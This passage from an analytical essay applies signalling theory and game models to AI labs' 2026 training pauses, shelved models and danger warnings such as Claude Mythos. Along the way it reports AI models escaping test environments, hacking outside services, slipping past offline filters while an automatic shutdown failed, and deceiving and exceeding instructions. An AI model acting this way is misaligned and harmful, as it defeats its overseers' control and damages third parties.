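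A standard is also of little use if nobody with power wants to enforce it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro after the administration that had obtained the White House commitments left office. The commitments still stood, but the new administration had rescinded the previous president's executive order on AI and favored lighter regulation. Precise wording makes a breach easier to see, but it doesn't ensure that the company is penalized. Mistral and Z.ai missed a precise deadline by more than a year, and the main visible consequence was a mention in other people's reports.

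Vague pledges can even do harm. Wang and colleagues warn that such pledges can create the illusion of significant action when nothing has changed. If a legislator postpones a law because the labs have made vague pledges, a careless lab gains a good deal from a promise it can hardly be caught breaking. The defence therefore works best when the pledge is specific and no law was likely anyway.

According to Nolan, the lawmakers' letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable for all future releases, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model. Google might have good reasons to keep some testers' names confidential. The other two requests would be easy for a lab that already intends to publish promptly to meet, and they would remove excuses for delay.

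## The training delays and pauses of 2026

The companies that signed in Seoul had promised to stop developing a model in the extreme case. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some of their most important work and gave safety as the reason. A lab usually gives up more by stopping work than by making a promise, so stopping may reveal more about whether the lab is careful. How much it reveals depends on what the lab gave up and whether a careless lab would have stopped too.

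### OpenAI's two pauses and a shelved model

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided job by job which could restart. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller ones continued.

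Outsiders learned about the two-week pause only when it was over. One earlier sign came in the first week of August, when OpenAI staff said at the Black Hat security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Outsiders could see only OpenAI's products, not whether a training run had stopped. Sixteen days after announcing the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organizations (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). OpenAI had delayed that release for extra safety tests, but outsiders can't tell how long the delay was without knowing the original release date.

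The second pause followed another escape. On September 20 an internal research model found a gap in the filters that kept it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It abandoned the affected run and planned a new one.

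OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dated this pause from September 20 to October 1, so it had been under way for five days before outsiders heard of it. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and OpenAI's public API kept running, so the pause was not visible to customers.

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Outsiders could see that the model never appeared, but they could not test it and knew of the October date only from the press. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2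 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*), so its customers waited at most about two months for a replacement.

### Anthropic's announcement of November 30

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

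Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). In the comments on a LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Some staff may have moved earlier. In September, 北京商报 reported that Anthropic had transferred about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams after its models escaped from tests, though the newspaper gave no source for the number.

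Outsiders can check the pause in general release most easily, because they can see whether a new model is on sale, though not whether Anthropic had one ready to sell. Some staff moves will show up in job titles and published research. Only internal logs would show whether Anthropic kept to the 14-day pretraining delay. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier and when their training has ended. It has begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, who may be able to check some of this.

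### Four ways to pay for a signal

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can convince others that it means what it says. It can *sink costs* by doing something expensive now, such as mobilizing troops, or *tie its hands* by ensuring that it will suffer if it backs down later, for example with a public vow that voters would punish it for breaking. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these methods differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of signal.

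| | Sender pays whatever it does later | The final cost depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays now** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Sender pays later** | Installment costs | Tying hands |

*Installment costs* are fixed costs that fall due in the future. In Quek's example of a nuclear base abroad, building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an installment cost. Governments pay *reducible costs* up front but can recover part of them by keeping their word. A state that builds bomb shelters, for instance, recovers some of the cost through lower losses if it goes to war.

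CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in 2023. Its examples include public commitments to test models (tying hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk), long-term accounting for the use of AI chips (installment) and investments in models that are easier to interpret (reducible). It also examined how companies signal through language model releases. Anthropic had held back its first chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar product, and CSET counted this decision as an installment cost.

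Small costs may add little credibility. In Quek's experiments, sunk, installment and hand-tying costs made a signal more credible to participants only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. Quek was studying international relations, and the public may judge companies differently.

Even a costly signal may not be credible. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk and installment costs would be poor signals because an aggressive government would willingly make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, since it has more to gain from being left alone until it is strong enough to attack.

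The same problem can arise with labs. In the first section's example, full trust was worth 10 to any lab, and each month of delay lost a careful lab 2 and a careless one 5. A two-month delay was enough to tell them apart. If trust is instead worth 30 to the careless lab, because legislators who trust it leave it free to race, that lab would accept a delay of up to six months. The careful lab would accept no more than five, so the careless lab would match any delay the careful lab was willing to make.

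Patell and Guest describe two further difficulties. The *power shift* problem is that if AI makes its owner far richer or more powerful, a penalty that looks large today may look trivial when the owner is tempted to break a commitment. The *type shift* problem is that the people in charge may be replaced or come to want different things.

They consider reducible costs more promising, and suggest that a government place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its word. A lab could do something similar. Suppose Anthropic had deposited $2 billion, to be returned in January if auditors found no sign of pretraining. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, an honest lab would lose about $12 million in interest over six weeks. A lab that secretly pretrained anyway, with a 50 percent chance of being caught, would expect to lose $1 billion. The deposit would show that the delay was real but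 not why the lab had delayed, because a lab that had always planned to wait until January would also get its money back.

### What kind of cost each action carried

Most of the actions in 2026 combine several kinds of cost. The table gives the main ones.

| Action | Main kind of cost | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause, announced in August | Sunk, because it was already over | OpenAI's statement, and later the release date of Astra |
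| OpenAI's largest planned run put on hold | Installment | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI's pause of September 20 to October 1 | Sunk for the days already past when OpenAI announced it, with hands tied by a condition for restarting | An incident report, but no change in ChatGPT |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Installment, through lost sales | The model's absence |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Partly sunk, mostly installment | Perhaps a later release of its next model |
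| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Tying hands, with an installment for each new model | Nothing directly |
| Anthropic's staff moves | Installment | Some job changes and publications |
| Anthropic's pause in general release | Installment, with hands tied by a condition for resuming | Whether new models are on sale |

By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up the sales it would have made before the replacement arrived. It had already spent the money to train the model, so that was not a cost of shelving it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. OpenAI therefore had new products to sell, although it had hoped that 6.1 would be a major improvement.

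In August OpenAI also took on a continuing expense. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is an installment cost, which the lab has to keep paying during normal work, unlike the cost of a pause.

Quek distinguishes installments that a sender cannot escape from those it can stop making. Almost all of the labs' installments are the second kind. Anthropic could start pretraining early, or OpenAI could switch off its monitoring, and outsiders might not find out for months. Quek suggests that a sender may also need to tie its hands, so that it would lose something by stopping.

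The labs committed themselves only loosely. OpenAI promised to restart training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. That condition depends on OpenAI's own confidence. Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment, so Anthropic could end it without breaking a promise. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that nobody could do it safely, but outsiders can't observe what Anthropic's leaders believe.

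The labs' spending on security came closest to being a reducible cost. OpenAI rebuilt its training environments at what it called "great cost". It recovers some of that if it keeps working carefully, because it will have fewer escapes to investigate. But a careless lab would also benefit from such spending, since no lab wants its weights stolen.

Patell and Guest also discuss *foreclosure guarantees*, actions that make it very difficult or impossible to break a promise later. Neither lab took such an action. OpenAI came closest when it abandoned the run in which the model had escaped, but it planned to train a replacement.

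### Would a careless lab have stopped anyway?

The Bayes test depends on how likely a careless lab would have been to announce the same delay, which nobody can observe. Such a lab might have delayed anyway because it was waiting for new chips, needed its computing power for customers, or had finished one stage of training and was moving on to the next. It would then lose nothing by calling the delay a safety measure.

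Suppose outsiders think there is a 30 percent chance that a lab is careful, and that a careful lab would announce a particular delay 90 percent of the time.

| Chance that a careless lab announces the same delay | Belief that the lab is careful after the announcement | Belief if it announces nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the top row, belief more than doubles. In the bottom row it doesn't change, however much the delay costs.

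A careless lab may be likely to have at least one reason to announce a delay, even if each reason is unlikely. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that its new chips are late, a 20 percent chance that it needs its existing chips for customers, and a 30 percent chance that it wants good publicity before a vote in Congress. If these are independent, the chance that at least one applies is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 55 percent. An announced delay then raises the belief that the lab is careful only from 0.30 to 0.41.

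Anthropic's delay could have an ordinary explanation. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the company had finished pretraining some new models and would now use its computing power for the later stages of training, "as part of a natural cycle". A third commenter, Heather A. Cam, noticed that the delay would end at about the time the new Congress took office, and worried that the delay was a feint.

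Dated internal records could help settle this. If Anthropic planned in September to start pretraining in November and reserved the chips for it, a careless lab in the same position would probably have gone ahead, and something like the top row would apply. If Anthropic had always planned to start in January, the bottom row would be closer. Amodei's statement that the delay ran "from November to January" implies that the original plan was to start in November, but he published no schedule.

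OpenAI may also have had an ordinary reason to pause, which was a shortage of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that heavy use of Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI was also considering a voluntary slowdown at the time. A lab in that position could pause training to free chips for its customers. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, and the model's escape better explains the September pause.

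But when a pause follows an accident, the accident itself is evidence against the lab, because careless labs have more accidents. Suppose the chance of such an escape within a year is 20 percent at a careful lab and 60 percent at a careless one. News of an escape lowers the belief that the lab is careful from 0.30 to about 0.13. If a careful lab always pauses after an escape and a careless one does so half the time, the pause raises that belief to 0.22. Pausing is better for the lab's reputation than carrying on, but outsiders who learn of both the escape and the pause should still trust the lab less than they did before.

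Public pressure makes the response even less informative. Condon reports that lawmakers and technology experts were pressing the labs to slow down, although President Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes". If that pressure would make a careless lab pause 90 percent of the time, belief after the escape and the pause would be only 0.14.

Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also escaped from tests that summer. The two labs were under similar pressure but made different choices within a week of each other, so the chance that a careless lab would pause was probably well below 100 percent. Their choices don't show which lab was more careful, because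 one may have needed a pause more than the other.

OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and businesses may not pay for an agent they have to watch constantly, so even a lab that cared little about safety might have shelved it. The decision is stronger evidence that OpenAI cares about safety if the faults were too rare for most customers to notice, but OpenAI has not published figures that would show this.

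### A large cost can buy little safety

How much a delay costs a lab doesn't determine how much safer it makes people. If OpenAI closed the gap in its internet filters in an afternoon, it may have prevented another escape at almost no cost, but any lab would have done the same, so the repair isn't evidence of OpenAI's type. Conversely, a lab that publicly burned a billion dollars would send an expensive signal without directly making anyone safer.

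*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates of the safety effect of Anthropic's delays. They come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI development, which includes a period when AI systems increasingly speed up the research that improves them. In this model, postponing pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic continued its research during those weeks, so it could still find better methods to use in January.

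The 14-day wait could matter more. The project estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which the project estimates would delay the same milestones by about 2 months and by 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. That forecast generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. All these figures are medians of wide distributions.

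None of these estimates measures what Anthropic gave up, but they are relevant to it. Amodei called six weeks a "very substantial" delay in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The commercial loss would be serious if the next model arrived six weeks late, but much smaller if Anthropic's researchers kept improving their methods in the meantime and its capabilities fell only three days behind. For example, if a new model would bring in an extra $200 million a week, a six-week delay would cost $1.2 billion and a three-day delay about $86 million.

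If Anthropic used the chips during those six weeks to improve its existing models, and that work was worth 80 percent as much as pretraining, it gave up only a fifth of the value of pretraining. To judge how much it gave up, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic used its computing power as well as when it started pretraining.

Stock prices can't settle the question for the August pause. Axios reported at the time that both labs were still preparing to go public. Even if they had been listed, a change in their share prices would have combined investors' views of the delay with their views of the danger that prompted it.

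### The case that the delays were sincere

RogerDearnaley argues that Anthropic's announcement was more than a delay, because the company was also moving researchers and spending money on security. This matters for the counterfactual test because a late delivery of chips might explain why pretraining had to wait, but it would not explain why capabilities researchers moved to safety work or why Anthropic held back models from general release. The more sacrifices a lab makes at once, the harder it is to explain them all by ordinary business reasons, unless a single reason, such as wanting a good reputation before new laws arrive, explains them all.

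Jacob Young, replying to Archimedes, argued that if Anthropic were secretly racing ahead, somebody inside would expose it. If 200 employees knew that pretraining had continued, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of telling the press, the chance that at least one would tell is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. In practice the chances are not independent, because employees have the same contracts, own shares in the company and hear the same explanations from managers. It still seems unlikely that a lab could hide a training run of that size for long.

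Whistleblowers are much less likely to expose a false motive for a real delay. If Anthropic's leaders had planned to wait until January anyway, perhaps ten people would know. If each had the same 1 percent chance of speaking out, the chance of exposure would be about 10 percent. They would also have less to expose, because only the explanation would be misleading. The whistleblower argument therefore gives outsiders good reason to believe that Anthropic postponed pretraining, but little reason to believe it did so for safety.

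Another commenter, Afterimage, thought that Anthropic would not fake a pause yet, because faking one would risk its reputation for a very minor gain. Afterimage expected that to change only when superintelligence was less than a few months away. The false friend in Sobel's model likewise gives honest advice until the gain from lying is large enough. If Afterimage is right, outsiders can believe that the 2026 delay is real, but they can infer little from it about what Anthropic would do in those last months.

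RogerDearnaley also wrote that OpenAI had already lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn, and that Chinese labs were falling behind because American companies had made their models harder to copy. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks without losing ground to its closest rival. A careless lab is more likely to accept a delay when its competitors are also slow, because it loses less ground by waiting.

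### What the critics reject

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says the 14-day wait left him almost speechless. He supposes that AI would be beyond human control after six more generations of models, and that no progress happens during each wait. Even on these assumptions, which he considers optimistic, the waits would delay the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

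This objection is about the size of the safety effect, and Anthropic could be sincere and still do far too little. But Häggström also points out that Anthropic will not adopt the longer waits it recommends unless its competitors have to do the same, which is relevant to judging what type of lab it is. Amodei thinks a wait of 60 to 90 days would be good policy for the industry but has accepted 14 days for his own company. Outsiders can infer that Anthropic will accept a two-week wait on its own but not, at present, a two-month one. A careful lab might also stop at two weeks if it believed a longer wait would let a more reckless lab take the lead.

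Lifland is less harsh. The AI Futures Project commends Amodei for publishing his thoughts and sees the 14-day wait as useful practice for longer ones. But it wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. It doubts that a one- or two-year lead over China is long enough to make superintelligent AI safe.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that, despite the August measures, neither lab was stopping and both still planned to go public. A coming share sale could have made a pause more expensive if it worried investors about growth, or less expensive if it reassured them that the company could avoid a disaster. Outsiders don't know which effect was stronger, so they can't use the measures' timing to judge how much OpenAI sacrificed.

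Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or a large part of its lead "at many points" for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decision forced by circumstances in ways that are not obvious. A forced sacrifice can be as large as a voluntary one, but a careless lab would have had to make it too.

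## Warnings that a model is dangerous

Anthropic had already held a model back from general release before November 2026. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to be sold to the public. Outsiders could check much of this warning, which is rarely true of a plateau claim or a pause pledge. Some critics accepted that the danger might be real but still suspected that Anthropic was using it to sell AI.

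### What Anthropic published and withheld

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The third was a chain of flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine.

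Anthropic also published a 244-page model card and a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published a card for a model it was not selling commercially.

Anthropic withheld the model and the details of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. For many of these flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the code, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text existed in April and has not changed since. This let Anthropic commit to specific claims without helping attackers, but readers can't use the hashes to check whether the claims are correct until the documents are released.

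Eleven organizations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined Anthropic as launch partners and received access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

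Anthropic loosened the restriction over time. In June, it reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it extended access to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it opened a program with three levels of access that let qualifying security professionals apply to use its most capable models.

### Why a warning also advertises

Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman appeared on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), where, Ding reports, he called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". The remark is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because Altman runs a competing lab and would have gained from that description whether or not it was fair, but a warning of this kind does advertise the model.

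A model has to understand a large program to find a flaw in it, and customers pay for that ability. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* points out that the danger came from general improvements rather than special training in hacking. A dangerous test result is therefore evidence that a lab is advanced. Suppose that one lab in three is advanced, and that tests reveal a serious hazard at 45 percent of advanced labs and 15 percent of the others. Proof of a hazard raises the probability that a lab is advanced from 33 to 60 percent, even if the lab says nothing else about its model.

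Anthropic also wrote in the same announcement that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a variety of coding tasks. In a product notice published that day, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon's cloud business called the model Anthropic's "most advanced AI model to date" and praised its coding and complex reasoning as well as its security skills.

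In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that warnings about AI's dangers can help to sell it, whether or not the speaker intends them to. His reason is that investors who have put enormous sums into AI need to believe they are buying an extraordinarily powerful technology, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilization. He does not conclude that the warnings are false, but writes that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement.

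Anthropic has also used danger in actual advertising. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a July commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI. The commercial may not have worked as intended. Gioino (2026) writes that Altman first took it for satire, and that ordinary viewers came away thinking that all AI companies, including Anthropic, were bringing about a dystopian future. Gioino compares this with what airlines learned about selling safety. The advertising value of a warning depends on its audience, since one that puts the public off AI altogether may still impress a software company choosing a coding assistant.

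### The June warning about AI that builds itself

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of warning, *When AI builds itself*. It argued that AI systems might soon design and develop their own successors, which it called *recursive self-improvement*, and that this could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Its evidence, as summarized in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, was that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, up from a few percent before early 2025, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development through a global arrangement that could verify that labs had slowed.

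The warning invited suspicion because it came a few days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) put the company's value at almost $1 trillion. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic really wanted to slow down, and that its figures showed a helpful technology rather than a great leap. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train". OpenAI had published its own concerns about recursive self-improvement in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). But OpenAI's agreement does little to make Anthropic's warning more credible, because OpenAI had much the same reasons to make AI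 sound powerful.

Giansiracusa also said that progress might or might not speed up. METR's November measurements show that it has, which weakens this part of the criticism. But in June outsiders could not check Anthropic's internal figures, and even accurate figures about code could not prove a forecast. By contrast, a maintainer who received a flaw report from Mythos Preview could test it the same day.

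A lab that stresses the power of its models also runs the risk that officials who believe its warnings may respond in ways it doesn't want. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that, around the time of the June warning, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, citing unspecified national security concerns. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's warnings caused the order.

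### A warning that a rival also hears

Ding's model, discussed earlier in relation to plateau claims, is mainly about warnings. Ding assumes that the announcement contains only proof of the hazard, and asks what a rival would infer from it and do in response.

A lab has just tested its model. It privately knows whether its research is *advanced*, meaning it has reached a milestone that a rival could still match. It also knows whether the test produced evidence of a dangerous capability. A lab that found such evidence can publish it or keep quiet. The evidence is verifiable, so a lab that found none can't issue a warning. Publishing has a cost, for outside validation or for removing details that would help attackers. Only the lab knows this cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum, *C*.

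After a warning, defenders protect themselves, for example by patching software. The rival either keeps to its planned pace or brings its next research investment forward. Proof of the hazard makes the rival more cautious because rushing looks riskier, but catching up is worth more to it if the sender is advanced. The rival therefore accelerates after a warning only if it thinks the probability that the sender is advanced is at least *u*. Without a warning, it keeps to its plan.

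The lab receives a reward, *b*, for warning. This includes its own benefit from the defenders' work and anything outsiders give it, such as a subsidy or good publicity. If the rival accelerates, the lab loses *K*, and an advanced lab loses more because it has a lead to protect. When the rival accelerates after a warning with probability *x*, a lab warns only if its publishing cost is below

*b* − *K* × *x*.

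Suppose 60 percent of the labs with hazard evidence are advanced (*q* = 0.6) and the rival's threshold is *u* = 0.5. Acceleration costs an advanced lab 2 and any other lab 1, and the maximum publishing cost is 6. The reward for warning is 2.

If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of lab would warn equally often. The rival would then put the probability that the sender was advanced at 0.6 and would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, an advanced lab would gain 2 and lose 2 by publishing a warning, so it would not publish. Every warning would then come from a lab that was not advanced, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. In the only stable outcome, the rival accelerates some of the time, just often enough to keep its belief that the sender is advanced at exactly 0.5, where it is indifferent between accelerating and not.

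Ding proves that, whenever *q* is above *u*, there is only one equilibrium in which labs issue warnings. With *K*<sub>H</sub> for an advanced lab's loss and *K*<sub>L</sub> for any other lab's, the rival is certain to accelerate once the reward reaches

*b*† = *K*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K*<sub>H</sub> − *K*<sub>L</sub>) / (*q* − *u*).

In this example, *b*† is 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 / 0.1 = 4. When the reward *b* is below *b*†, the chance of acceleration is *b*/*b*†, which is 2/4 = 0.50 at a reward of 2 and 3/4 = 0.75 at a reward of 3.

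| | Reward of 2 | Reward of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an advanced lab with evidence warns | 16.7% | 25% |
| Chance that another lab with evidence warns | 25% | 37.5% |
| Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the rival accelerates after a warning | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Advanced labs stay silent more often because they have more to lose from a race. At a reward of 2, an advanced lab publishes a warning only if the publishing cost is below 1, while any other lab publishes if the cost is below 1.5. If two labs had identical evidence and a publishing cost of 1.2, the advanced lab would therefore stay silent and the other would publish. On seeing a warning, a rival that understands this lowers its estimate of the sender's progress from 0.6 to 0.5 but does not doubt the hazard.

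A higher reward brings more warnings but leaves the rival's estimate unchanged. The reward encourages advanced labs to warn, but the rival responds by accelerating more often, which leads just enough of those labs to stay silent to keep the estimate the same. Out of every 100 labs with evidence, the number whose warning sets off an acceleration rises from 10 to 22.5. An official who checked only that the warnings were valid and came from the same mix of labs as before would miss this increase. The estimate stays exactly constant only because there is a single rival with one threshold. If accelerating hurts some rivals more than others, Ding finds that a higher reward raises the estimate a little.

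The Mythos warning fits this model only partly. Anthropic published benchmark scores along with its warning, so rivals could see its progress directly. A week later, OpenAI expanded a program that had given security defenders access to its models since February. Ding writes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, and cautions against equating wider access for defenders with faster research.

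### When warnings make an accident less likely

A warning can prevent an accident by getting flaws fixed, or help cause one by making a rival hurry. Ding proves that a warning lowers the risk on balance if the lab's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would also hurt the lab. Such a lab bears the cost of publishing and may lose ground to its rival, so it would warn only if the fixes lowered the probability of an accident by more than the rival's haste was expected to raise it. Its decision to warn is therefore evidence that the warning makes people safer, whatever the distribution of publishing costs.

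This no longer holds when outsiders reward warnings. Suppose, in the same example, that fixes lower the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, acceleration raises it by 4, and the lab would lose 25 in an accident. The fixes are worth 25 × 0.03 = 0.75 to the lab, and outsiders provide the rest of its reward.

| Outside reward | Total reward | Labs with evidence that warn | Chance of acceleration after a warning | Change in accident risk per warning (points) | Average change per lab with evidence (points) |
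|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 7.5% | 0.19 | −2.25 | −0.17 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 15% | 0.38 | −1.5 | −0.23 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 20% | 0.50 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| 2.25 | 3 | 30% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.75 | 3.5 | 35% | 0.88 | +0.5 | +0.18 |

Without an outside reward for warning, each warning does the most good, but labs seldom warn because they ignore the harm an accident would do to others. A modest reward helps because it leads labs to warn more often, but a large one makes the rival so likely to hurry that warnings do more harm than good. Ding finds that if a lab's own stake in avoiding an accident is large enough, even a small reward raises the risk.

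In the case described in the first row of the table, all labs may also stay silent. If the rival would treat any warning as proof that the sender was advanced, no lab would want to be the first to give one. Ding considers this outcome fragile, because a lab that isn't advanced has the most to gain from being the first to warn, and a rival who realized this would not accelerate in response.

The charge that warnings are marketing matters even if every warning is true, because a true warning can still bring outside rewards such as new customers, press coverage and a higher share price. If the Mythos warning brought Anthropic enough of these rewards, its willingness to warn doesn't show that the fixes outweighed the effect on its rivals. The fixes may still have outweighed that effect, given that more than 10,000 flaws were found, but showing this requires evidence from the fixes themselves.

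The result also depends on the lab and the public facing the same accident. Otherwise, a lab's warning might protect its own users while the rival's haste endangered everyone else, and the lab would have no reason to consider that danger.

### Reporting in confidence

A lab could instead send its evidence to defenders without letting its rival know. If labs could report only this way and the reports never leaked, the rival would keep to its planned pace and advanced labs would lose their special reason to stay silent. But a confidential report may reach fewer defenders.

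Ding also works out what happens when labs can choose between a public and a confidential report. In the example with a total reward of 2, if a confidential report earns the same outside reward, 1.25, but lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, it is worth 1.75 to the lab. Labs that are not advanced still report publicly. Of the advanced labs that report, about 71 percent do so publicly and 29 percent confidentially. The rival's belief after a public warning remains 0.5, but the chance that the rival accelerates drops from 0.50 to 0.125, since at any higher chance every advanced lab would choose confidentiality. Both kinds of lab report more often, and the average reduction in accident risk per lab with evidence rises from 0.20 to about 0.73 points.

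Labs will ignore the confidential channel if a public warning is worth much more to them. In this example, they ignore it when a confidential report is worth less than 1. If the outside reward came entirely from publicity, a confidential report would earn none of it and be worth only 0.5. Labs would then report only in public, and the rival would accelerate as often as before.

A law that made every lab publish its evidence would have the opposite effect. Advanced labs could no longer hide by staying silent, so the rival's belief after each warning would be 0.6 and the rival would always accelerate. Each published finding would raise the risk by 1 point on average. If the law instead required labs to report every finding confidentially, each report would lower the risk by 2 points. These figures depend on the assumption that the harm from haste outweighs the benefit of fixes.

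In practice, private channels may not stay hidden from rivals. Google, one of Anthropic's launch partners, develops its own frontier models. Anthropic had good reason to include Google, because it maintains software that billions of people use, but doing so gave a competitor access to the model.

### Why an honest lab might keep quiet

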